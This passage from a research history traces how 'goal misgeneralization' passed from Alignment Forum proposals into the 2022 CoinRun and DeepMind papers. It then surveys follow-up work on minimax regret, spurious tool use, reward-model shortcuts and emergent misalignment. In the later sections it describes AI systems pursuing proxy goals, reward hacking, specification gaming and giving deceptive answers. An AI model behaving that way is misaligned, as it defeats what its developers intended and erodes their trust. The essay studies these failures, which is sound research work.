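The team kept Barnett's rules almost unchanged and adapted another Procgen game, Heist, to implement them. Barnett had also suggested writing two comparison agents by hand, one that collected keys as well as possible and one that opened chests as well as possible. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, this would be evidence that it had learned the wrong goal. In their forum post about the results, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, instead inferred the agent's goal from watching what it did. (The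 username "jbkjr" belongs to Jack Koch.)

A researcher could have arrived at the general idea of a wrong goal in many ways, but the team named the posts from which it took these two designs. This is some of the strongest evidence in the record of where the 2022 papers got their ideas.

### An old disagreement about search

Hubinger thought that an agent's capabilities could generalize without its objective only if the agent did some kind of internal search. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* suggests that researchers might have to build an optimization procedure into the network as a layer. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with ordinary networks that had no such layer, and the agents' capabilities still generalized without their objectives.

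Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had separately drafted a proposal for the same kind of demonstration. Commenting on Hubinger's post, Shah disagreed that search was necessary. A system could learn rules of thumb that still worked in new situations, and an observer could infer a goal from its behaviour by taking Dennett's intentional stance. DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* takes the same position three years later and cites Dennett for its definition of a goal.

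Other readers had a similar exchange about Barnett's proposal. One doubted that an agent with a very simple policy would count as a mesa-optimizer, even if it collected too many keys. Another asked why this mattered, since the danger came from capabilities generalizing when the objective did not. The first reader agreed that the experiment would be valuable either way. So forum writers had begun to separate goal misgeneralization from mesa-optimization well before anyone published the idea at a conference.

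Shah also wanted an example that would convince machine learning researchers, and preferred a realistic environment such as the building game Minecraft. Shah doubted that existing networks would learn general skills in simple environments, and thought the agent would probably just fail if the maze became larger. Shah had no plans to run the experiment soon and invited others to take it up.

Hubinger worried instead that the demonstration might be trivial. If researchers deliberately make two rewards identical in training, nobody should be surprised when the agent learns the wrong one. This objection applies to the cheese maze, because the researchers fixed the cheese in the corner. It applies less to CoinRun, because the game's designers had already put the coin at the end of every level and the researchers only moved it for the test.

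### Who did the work

Koch, Langosco and their collaborators met through the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms temporary teams to work on the risks of advanced AI. The forum post lists five participants: Koch, Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey. All except Le are also authors of the 2022 paper, with David Krueger and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau. Langosco and colleagues credit the main ideas as follows:

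| Part of the paper | Who proposed it |
|---|---|
| Demonstrating goal misgeneralization | Koch and Langosco, independently |
| Using Procgen, and the CoinRun demonstration | Sharkey |
| Cheese maze | Hubinger, in a forum post |
| Keys and Chests | Barnett, in a forum post |
| Enlarging the region where the cheese could appear | Krueger |
| Separate tests of the actor and the critic | Sharkey, with Langosco's help |
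| Definition based on agents and devices | Krueger, using earlier work by Orseau and colleagues |
| The name "goal misgeneralization" | Shah |

"Independently" here means only that Koch and Langosco did not get the idea from each other, and both may have known of the forum's proposals. Hubinger, Shah and Barnett had all called for such a demonstration by then, so five people had made similar suggestions within about two years. Merton would have expected this, since many people were focused on the same problem. But the five were part of one conversation, and the later ones could read what the earlier ones had written.

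Krueger and Orseau did much to turn the project into a conference paper, but neither started it. The paper's link to Krueger's group at Cambridge can therefore mislead readers about its origin. Krueger joined after the team had posted its first preprint, when the idea, the games and the main CoinRun result already existed. Krueger then made major contributions to the writing and suggested the formal definition and an experiment. Orseau joined later still, after the deadline for adding authors to the conference submission, and ran the 20-by-20 grid check that Langosco and Krueger had designed.

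The acknowledgements support this. In both versions, the team gives special thanks to Shah and Hubinger for guidance "throughout the course of this project", so it had regular contact with the people who had developed the idea on the forum. In the conference version, the team also thanks several readers not named in the earlier one, including Dan Hendrycks, who had built standard tests of how image classifiers cope with distorted pictures, and Robert Kirk, lead author on a survey of generalization in reinforcement learning.

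The two 2022 papers are not independent of each other either, so we should not count them as two separate discoveries. Shah had a role in both, and DeepMind's researchers cite the Langosco paper for the basic problem, repeat its CoinRun experiment and present their own definition as a generalization of the Langosco paper's.

DeepMind's group had another close link to the forum's account. Four of its seven authors, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and Zachary Kenton, had written a 2020 article on specification gaming with Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" and wrote "2-D Robustness". The article was about flawed rewards, so the collaboration is evidence of contact but not of where this idea came from.

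DeepMind's researchers learned about one of their examples, the agent that learned by following a companion, from Edward Hughes, who had worked on the agent but was not an author of their paper. They could describe this existing result in their own terms, much as they did with image classifiers from the academic literature.

### Who paid for it

AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy funded the project. The 2022 version also lists the Long-Term Future Fund and the German Research Foundation as funders that supported Sharkey. The Long-Term Future Fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism and made grants for work on the long-run future. The German Research Foundation is Germany's main public funder of academic science. DeepMind's paper lists no outside funder.

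Geirhos and colleagues had more conventional support, from funders with no connection to effective altruism. They acknowledge a Max Planck graduate school, the German Research Foundation, Germany's research ministry, Canada's research council for science and engineering, and IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services.

Both papers list the German Research Foundation as a funder, though under different grants. Sharkey was also at the University of Tübingen, where Geirhos and several co-authors worked. A shared funder and university don't establish that the CoinRun experiment came from the research on shortcuts, and the earlier version of the CoinRun paper doesn't cite Geirhos and colleagues.

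Grants from alignment funders are equally weak evidence that the idea came from the forum. Hubinger and Barnett had published their proposals before the camp team existed, and the funders did not write them. The grants do help explain why anyone ran the experiments. Forum writers had been asking for a demonstration since 2019, and Shah had a proposal but no time to pursue it. The camp brought together people willing to do the programming and gave them a reason to finish it.

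### From "inner alignment" to "goal misgeneralization"

The name changed twice on its way from the forum to the conference. In the 2019 paper, inner alignment concerned only mesa-optimizers, but forum writers soon applied it to any system that skilfully pursued the wrong objective. Hubinger, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, tried in 2020 to end the confusion with a diagram of how the problems were related:

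inner alignment → objective robustness

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

Each arrow means that solving the problems on the left would also solve the one on the right. Intent alignment roughly means that the system aims at something acceptable to people, and impact alignment means that what it does is acceptable. The reverse of each arrow doesn't necessarily hold, so a system could fail at objective robustness without being a mesa-optimizer. Forum writers could therefore use the term "objective robustness" to name the problem in systems that do no search.

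The matching definition of capability robustness was less successful. A system is capability robust if it "performs well on its behavioral objective" outside its training data. One reader of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* objected that it was unclear what counts as performing well, and gave the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system and causes a disaster. The diagram implies that this researcher must lack capability robustness, but the reader could not see in what sense.

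Koch, Langosco and their colleagues adopted the term "objective robustness" in 2021, but described a deeper problem with it in a forum post on terminology, published on the same day as their results. The behavioral objective is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from a system's actions. If the method assumes that everything the system does is deliberate, then an agent that keeps walking into a wall must want to walk into the wall. No agent could be incompetent at pursuing its objective, and the difference between the two kinds of robustness would disappear. If the method instead allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reflect unusual preferences.

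The post compared Hubinger's and Shah's ways of dealing with this. Hubinger starts from the objective inside the system and asks whether it matches the training objective. Shah starts from behaviour in new situations and places failures on a spectrum from incompetence to skilled behaviour that people don't want. Shah strongly preferred the second approach but warned readers not to count this as independent support. The post's description of that approach came from Shah's own talks, comments and conversations with the team, so the warning is unusually direct evidence that the team got the idea from Shah.

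The team kept the term "objective robustness" in 2021 because "inner misalignment" might have led readers to think the team had demonstrated mesa-optimization. They were not fully satisfied with "objective robustness" and invited other suggestions. They hoped clearer language would also help machine learning researchers, who already knew about ordinary robustness failures, understand the forum's concern.

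By the 2022 conference, the team had switched to Shah's term. In a footnote, they explain that "goal" refers to goal-directed behaviour in general. In reinforcement learning, the word can also mean a particular state that an agent has to reach, such as a square in a maze. The new term suits machine learning researchers better because they normally use "objective" for the function that training optimizes, which was correct in these experiments. "Misgeneralization" also places the problem within generalization, which they already studied. In March 2022, Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind used a mixture of the old and new terms, "objective misgeneralisation".

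Between 2021 and 2022, the name of the idea changed more than its substance. In a 2021 ICML abstract, Langosco and Sharkey described agents that keep their capabilities out of distribution but pursue the wrong objective. The 2022 abstract has almost the same sentence, with "goal" instead of "objective". The main conceptual addition was a test based on agents and devices, which replaced an informal appeal to the intentional stance.

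### What the papers cite

The reference lists show how much each group acknowledged the other's work:

| Paper | Forum writing on learned goals | "Risks from Learned Optimization" | Geirhos and colleagues' survey | D'Amour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues (2020) | No | No | – | Not yet published |
| Langosco and colleagues, 2021 version | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Langosco and colleagues, 2022 version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
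| *Goal Misgeneralization* | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Geirhos and colleagues list 143 references but nothing by the forum's writers on mesa-optimization or inner alignment, although their survey appeared ten months after the 2019 paper. The closest reference is an essay on the tank legend by Gwern Branwen, a regular contributor to LessWrong, but it is about whether the legend is true and proposes no theory of learned goals. Geirhos and colleagues use "alignment" in its ordinary sense when they hope their work will bring about "a better alignment between learned and intended solutions", so the phrase is not a sign of influence.

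The 2021 version of the Langosco paper cites four Alignment Forum posts: Hubinger's proposal, Hubinger's post on terminology, Barnett's proposal and Mikulik's "2-D Robustness". It also cites Torralba and Efros on dataset bias, and explains that models usually fail out of distribution because they learn spurious correlations. It suggests that invariant risk minimization and Krueger's risk extrapolation might help an agent learn what causes its reward. The team therefore already knew some of the academic literature, including Krueger's work on spurious correlations, before Krueger joined them.

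Langosco and colleagues cited work on shortcut learning and underspecification only in the conference version of their paper, where they use the survey on shortcuts to explain why a network might prefer a proxy with simpler features. They also added the 2010 paper that they credit for the evolution analogy. In that paper, Satinder Singh and colleagues had observed that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if its designers train it on a proxy. Langosco's team had already run its experiments before adding these citations, so the cited works helped the team explain its results better but can't be where the experiments came from.

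The conference version also added older forum material. It cites Yudkowsky's article on optimization daemons, a 2016 essay by Christiano on the universal prior, a 2017 post by Jessica Taylor and LessWrong's entry on mesa-optimization. The team evidently remained open about where its ideas came from as the paper became more academic.

*Goal Misgeneralization* gives less of this history. Its 57 references include two Alignment Forum posts, but one is about training AI systems through debate and the other about how failures of AI might spread through society. It doesn't cite Mikulik's post, although the post made the same distinction between capabilities and objectives. Shah certainly knew the post, because he had linked to it in a summary of the team's results for the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021. So the missing citation doesn't show that DeepMind's researchers were unaware of Mikulik's work,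 and the lack of a citation to Geirhos and colleagues doesn't show that they were unaware of the research on shortcuts. They cited several of the same studies as Geirhos and colleagues, including those on wolves in snow and on X-rays from different hospitals.

Both communities also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It is a plausible common source, because Christiano, who wrote about alignment for forum readers, co-wrote it with machine learning researchers at Google and OpenAI. But the later papers used it for different purposes. Geirhos and colleagues cite it when discussing reward hacking, while Hubinger and colleagues took their definition of robustness from it. DeepMind's researchers refer to its section on distribution shift when they describe the broader problem that includes goal misgeneralization. The 2016 paper may have given both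 communities a shared vocabulary, but none of these uses concerns the distinction between losing a skill and misdirecting it, and there is no sign that either community took that distinction from the paper.

### Krueger as a link between the communities

Krueger, who had worked on both sides before 2021, co-wrote the 2018 paper on the "reward-result gap", from which Hubinger and colleagues took their concept of a behavioral objective. Part of the forum's 2019 account therefore came from machine learning researchers, several of them at DeepMind. When Krueger and DeepMind took up the account in 2022, it also included the mazes, the proxies and the separation of capabilities from goals.

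Krueger was also linked to the research on shortcuts through Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, who co-authored both the risk extrapolation paper and Geirhos and colleagues' survey, which appeared in the same year. Jacobsen ran the survey's experiment with stars and moons. Krueger had therefore written a paper with one of the people who defined shortcut learning before joining Langosco's team to work on goal misgeneralization.

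These connections make it unlikely that the finished 2022 paper was independent of either community. They are weaker evidence about the origin of the idea, because Krueger arrived too late to have supplied it. Krueger's arrival most clearly affected the definition, since "agents and devices" is not in the earlier version's reference list. The added citations on shortcuts and underspecification also fit Krueger's background, but the paper doesn't credit anyone in particular for them.

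### Were these the first demonstrations?

In the 2021 abstract, Langosco and Sharkey claimed "the first explicit empirical demonstrations" of the failure. The 2022 abstract drops the word "explicit". The 2022 paper also states that goal misgeneralization had not been the focus of any previous "academic work", which does not rule out earlier discussion on the forum. In the 2021 version, Langosco and Sharkey conceded that people who train such agents might generally know that this kind of failure was possible, but argued that these people had seldom discussed it separately from other robustness failures.

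The word "explicit" mattered because the failure already existed in at least one published agent, which Jacob Hilton and colleagues had trained on CoinRun and analysed in a 2020 article. Their analysis suggested that the agent valued the coin. jbkjr and Langosco tested this agent on levels where the coin had been moved and found that the agent ran to the end of the level, as their own agents did. Hilton replied that the test had changed more than they realised, because the agent had been trained on the original CoinRun and the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version. Hilton still had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

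Two 2019 academic studies of agents, de Haan and colleagues' on causal confusion and Song and colleagues' on irrelevant features, came close to demonstrating goal misgeneralization. But they measured lost performance, so neither clearly demonstrates the failure as Langosco and colleagues define it.

The claim is harder to defend under DeepMind's broader definition. The appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* lists the 2016 classifier that detected snow and the 2018 classifier that identified hospitals as examples. If they qualify, academic researchers had demonstrated goal misgeneralization years before the CoinRun experiment and before the forum had a name for it. DeepMind's researchers claim to be first only in applying the idea to distribution shift that an agent causes by its own actions and to a language model that learns from examples in its prompt. Who came first therefore depends partly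 on whether classifiers can have goals.

Reactions on the forum support the narrower claim about agents. Shah, who had followed the subject closely for two years, was glad that the experiments had "finally been run" and that there were now actual examples, and apparently knew of no earlier ones. This is good evidence of what forum readers knew, but they could have missed a similar result published under another name.

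Shah's "finally" also indicates that the forum saw the work as a test of an idea its members already had. The team described it the same way. jbkjr and Langosco hoped their examples would convince machine learning researchers, especially those who studied robustness, that the problem existed, though they wrote that this "may already seem obvious to many in this community", meaning the forum's readers. They wanted to follow the example of a well-known OpenAI video of a boat-racing game, in which the boat circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. The video had made flawed rewards easy to explain to outsiders, and the team wanted CoinRun to do the same for learned goals. In the 2021 paper, they describe this aim more formally, as introducing the problem "to a broader audience".

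## Have the two lines of research met since 2022?

The two lines of research have met, but mostly through goal misgeneralization research borrowing from work on shortcuts. Several researchers who study goal misgeneralization now cite that work and share some of its assumptions. Shortcut researchers have moved on from classifiers to robots and language-model agents, but they have made less use of the idea of a learned goal.

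### How a wrong goal survives a few corrections

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, but they did not try smaller percentages. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, published in July 2025 by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including David Krueger, addresses the problem of training levels that break the usual pattern being rare.

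They sort the levels of a game by whether training on them can discourage a proxy goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so an agent loses no reward by pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one of the best policies for the proxy does badly on the true goal.

A small example shows why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose that a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze and 0 otherwise. The cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes, but in only 10% of the mazes the mouse meets later. We can compare a policy that goes to the cheese with one that goes to the corner and never comes across the cheese on the way:

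| Policy | Average return in training | Average return later | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

Training seldom finds a perfect policy. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the best average return, it may stop at the corner policy, which is only 0.01 short.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and ε the shortfall that training tolerates, with all returns between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can therefore return such a policy. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is, because it leaves out inductive bias.

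Their alternative training objective uses regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible result in a level:

regret of π = best possible return in the level − return of π in the level

In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the current policy has the highest average regret, and the goal is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. Against the corner policy, the adversary would choose only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, and the policy's regret there is 1. The policy that goes to the cheese has no regret in any maze, so the lowest possible worst case is 0. A policy within 0.02 of that has an average regret of at most 0.02 on any mix of mazes the adversary could have chosen, including the mazes the policy meets later.

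It matters that the adversary maximizes regret instead of minimizing reward, because in some mazes walls block off the cheese. An adversary that minimized reward could keep choosing these mazes, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. These mazes have zero regret, since no policy could do better.

The guarantee assumes that developers can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that research on spurious correlations in supervised learning makes a similar assumption about correct feedback. They also concede that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

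### The gridworld results

They tested the idea in three gridworlds. Two were mazes with cheese, where the proxy was either the corner or a dish that usually held the cheese. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained with none.

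The standard method, domain randomization, draws training levels from a fixed mix. It produced goal misgeneralization in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent it.

The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent has high regret and train it on those. One method, ACCEL, also edits stored levels at random to make similar ones. Calculating regret requires the best possible return in a level. The researchers either estimated it from the highest return the agent had earned there or computed it exactly with an algorithm that solves the level.

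In the corner maze, every regret-based method prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact calculations prevented it in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels. With estimated returns, however, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. An agent seldom earns a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimates were misleading and the adversary selected the wrong levels.

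When there were no distinguishing levels to start with, ACCEL succeeded only if its random edits could create some. Unlike the researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun, developers who use this method don't have to know the proxy in advance. But their simulator still has to be able to produce the situations that expose the proxy.

### Predicting goals from the history of training

Brown and Young used ideas from both lines to predict which goal an agent will learn. Developers train the leading language models in several stages, so Brown and Young asked how earlier goals affect later ones. They trained 12 agents to reach a single object and 96 more to reach one object and then another. Some of the 276 test environments contained a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

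The researchers' model, latent policy gradients, uses a simple rule to explain why agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. Under this rule, training on an object raises its value to a fixed level and divides the increase among the object's features in proportion to their squared salience.

Suppose that the fixed level is 1, the squared salience of crosses and rings is 4 each, and that of red is 1. If training starts from zero and we ignore interactions between features, the rule gives these values:

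| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Red cross only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

At the start of the second stage, the red ring is already worth 0.20 because it is red. Training adds the missing 0.80, of which 0.16 goes to red and 0.64 to rings. Red ends up with a higher value than after one stage, and rings end up with a lower one. The value of crosses doesn't change, so the agent would still slightly prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though its most recent training was on rings.

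Brown and Young fitted the full model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting second object in the maze. They compared it with versions that used less of the training history. The table shows how often each version predicted the more frequent outcome, leaving out near-ties:

| What the model uses | Accuracy, counting "reaches neither object" as an outcome | Accuracy for the choice between the two objects |
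|---|---|---|
| All stages in order | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| The last stage only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

Knowing about the earlier stage of training clearly helps to predict an agent's behaviour. Knowing the order of the stages adds little on average, although reversing it sometimes changed an agent's preferences considerably. A version of the predictor fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the behaviour of two-stage agents much better than chance.

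The fitted saliences depend on the setting. Crosses had by far the highest salience. Black had the lowest, probably because the maze walls were black too. Brown and Young mention research suggesting that much longer training might make salience and earlier goals matter less.

Brown and Young's model closely resembles the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts the blocking effect that Geirhos and colleagues had compared to shortcut learning. Brown and Young also cite both Geirhos and colleagues and de Haan and colleagues when explaining why salient features matter. Their work is probably the closest meeting of the two lines so far, because the same account of competing features now predicts what an agent will pursue.

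### Methods that keep more than one answer open

*Goal Misgeneralization* proposed keeping several functions that fit the training data and asking a person when the functions disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn had already developed a related method for classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Their method first learns several functions that fit the labelled data but give different answers on unlabelled data from the new setting. It then uses a few labels from that setting to choose between them. If the task is to tell wolves from huskies, one function might detect snow and another might detect the animal, and a labelled photograph of a wolf on grass would show which to keep.

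Lee, Yao and Finn report that their method does much better than earlier ones when the training data are highly underspecified. They describe it as learning "different possible meanings of labels", which is close to the forum's question of which goal a reward stands for. Open Philanthropy helped to fund both their work and Langosco and colleagues' project.

Armstrong and colleagues took the same two steps in CoinRun, but with two candidate reward functions instead of classifiers. The answer to one yes-or-no question was enough to choose between the reward functions. The team also built a "prudent" version that maximized the average of the two rewards without receiving that answer.

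Their agent got the coin more often than the standard agent, but it had the advantage of continuing to learn in the altered levels, though without reward information from them. A developer could use the method only after collecting examples of the new situation, and *Diversify and Disambiguate* has the same requirement.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model in place of a person. They paused the training of a cheese-maze agent after two thirds of its steps and showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of its behaviour. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then put the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, had the language model compare pairs of its routes, and trained a new reward function on about 1,800 of these comparisons. The agent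 finished its training in the original mazes with the new reward.

They repeated this for different sizes of the corner region in which the cheese could appear. The new reward improved results in unfamiliar mazes for seven sizes and made no difference for three. It didn't help in the hardest case, where the cheese was always in the same corner square. The language model was also biased toward whichever route came second, picking it in 56% of the pairs and the first in 43%.

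### Shortcuts in robots and language-model agents

Research on shortcuts has been moving towards systems that act. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) applies the term to robots trained for many tasks and examines the role of diversity and fragmentation in their training data. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives a formal definition, citing invariant risk minimization. Let u be the features that should determine a robot's action a, such as an object's shape and position, and let v be a shortcut feature, such as a background texture. A policy without shortcuts satisfies

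P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

This means that once the robot has the relevant features, the texture doesn't affect what it does. A policy that violates the condition has learned a shortcut, whether the robot drops the object or skilfully picks up the wrong one. The definition therefore covers goal misgeneralization in robots but doesn't distinguish it from a loss of skill.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for code. The reward depended only on the final answer. In some runs, every factual question came with an irrelevant cue, such as a tag that looked like an entry in a web index.

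They then added the cue to mathematics problems. On one set of school-level problems, the model searched the web 40.1% of the time with the web-index tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a developer who checked only the answers would probably have missed the shortcut.

Cues that suggested programming had little such effect when the researchers attached them to the mathematics problems in training. Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. During training, the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Programming cues attached to factual questions also had little effect, so a cue's meaning seems to matter too.

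The conclusion about skill resembles Langosco and colleagues' point that an agent needs general skills before it can misuse them. But search was always paired with the task the model learned well and Python with the task it didn't learn well, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of skill from other differences between the tools. Each result also comes from a single training run.

This failure is better described as a shortcut that the reward did not discourage than as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires the agent to earn little reward in the new setting, but this model usually still earned its reward. DeepMind's definition requires correct training feedback, but the feedback here never distinguished useful searches from useless ones. Yang and colleagues changed the feedback by having another language model judge whether each use of a tool was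 necessary. The agent lost half a point for every unnecessary use, which almost eliminated the useless searches.

### Reward models and narrow fine-tuning

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines spurious correlations in reward models that judge text and images together. Such a model can err by relying on only one of the two, for instance by scoring an answer's wording without checking it against the image. The paper uses academic vocabulary and cites Geirhos and colleagues.

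When a reward model learns a shortcut and a language model learns to exploit it, the same error can fall into two categories. It is shortcut learning in the reward model and, under DeepMind's definitions, specification gaming in the language model, which is maximizing a flawed reward. The language model's behavior would be goal misgeneralization only if the reward model had scored every training answer correctly.

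*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a case of that kind. Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using only accurate labels from a human engineer. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two goals produce the same answers in training but different answers on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper's proof about objectives that agree in training applies here, so accurate labels alone can't rule out the second goal.

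Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and found that the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. If the designers wanted insecure code but good behaviour everywhere else, the case fits DeepMind's definition fairly well, because the training examples were consistent with both "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general", and the models kept their skills. But the examples themselves showed bad behaviour, so we could also say that the models learned the behaviour in their data.

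*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, takes the second view. It places Betley and colleagues' result under "data imitation" and treats goal misgeneralization as a separate cause of deception. But it also calls the effect "cross-domain misgeneralization", so its terminology doesn't settle the question.

Some of the people who developed the theory of learned goals later worked on emergent misalignment. "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025) shares two authors, Evan Hubinger and Vladimir Mikulik, with "Risks from Learned Optimization", and one, Jonathan Uesato, with DeepMind's 2022 paper. The broader misbehaviour it reports follows from reward hacking, so the training feedback was flawed and DeepMind's definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't apply. Brown and Young cite both studies among the reasons for their own research,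 but their maze experiments can't show whether features compete in the same way in a language model.

### Which papers cite the other line?

The reference lists show the same one-sided pattern as the methods:

| Work | The 2022 goal misgeneralization papers | "Risks from Learned Optimization" | Research on shortcuts or spurious correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | Yes | No | Yes |
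| Brown and Young | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | Yes | No | No |
| *AI Deception*, section on goal misgeneralization | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, but with an emphasis on shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies. They also cite Hubinger's and Barnett's 2019 forum proposals, so forum posts still appear in the academic literature on goals.

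Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't cite one close parallel to their work. In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues proposed training classifiers to do well on the group of examples where they do worst, such as cows on beaches. Yang and colleagues explain that a model that relies on a shortcut can have a low average loss but a high loss on its worst group. Minimax regret corrects the same weakness of averages. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace it to Leonard Savage's 1951 paper on decision theory, although they do cite later methods against spurious correlations. They may have arrived at minimax regret without drawing on Sagawa's work, but the missing citation doesn't prove that.

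### A wider and looser use of the term

The term "goal misgeneralization" is now common outside machine learning research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents it as one of two routes to misalignment and illustrates it with an agent that learned to collect a coin. The other is goal misspecification, in which developers give the system a flawed objective. DeepMind's researchers drew the same distinction in 2022.

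*AI Deception* uses "goal misgeneralization" in a stronger sense, for a system that has internalized a proxy as a "persistent, independent goal". In the survey's example, a student who copies homework for a good grade is reward hacking, while a student who has made getting an A+ a goal and cheats on the final exam to achieve it shows goal misgeneralization. The survey also discusses mesa-optimization and deceptive alignment under the same heading.

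Neither of the 2022 definitions requires an internalized goal, and the CoinRun agent does not deceive anyone. The survey defines deception more loosely, requiring only that a system's signals produce false beliefs that benefit the system, whatever its intentions. The survey also uses its terms somewhat inconsistently, since an earlier section applies "objective misgeneralization" to models that exploit poorly specified objectives, which DeepMind would call specification gaming.

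Other writers omit the requirement that the agent keep its skills, which made the idea distinctive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, explains goal misgeneralization only as the concern that goals which lead to good performance in training may not do so in novel situations.

The term also appears in research on how experts and companies assess AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, lists "reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation" as ways people may introduce misaligned behaviour while designing a system. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to such risks, uses the same definition and quotes an IBM document that describes the problem, without naming it, as "applying learned goals inappropriately to new or unforeseen situations".

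Some of the 272 experts doubted that AI systems have goals of their own. One attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model". Another counted any harmful action that humans did not intend as "pursuing a goal", even if the goal did not arise the way a person's would. The second view is close to the behavioural approach that Shah and the CoinRun team took.
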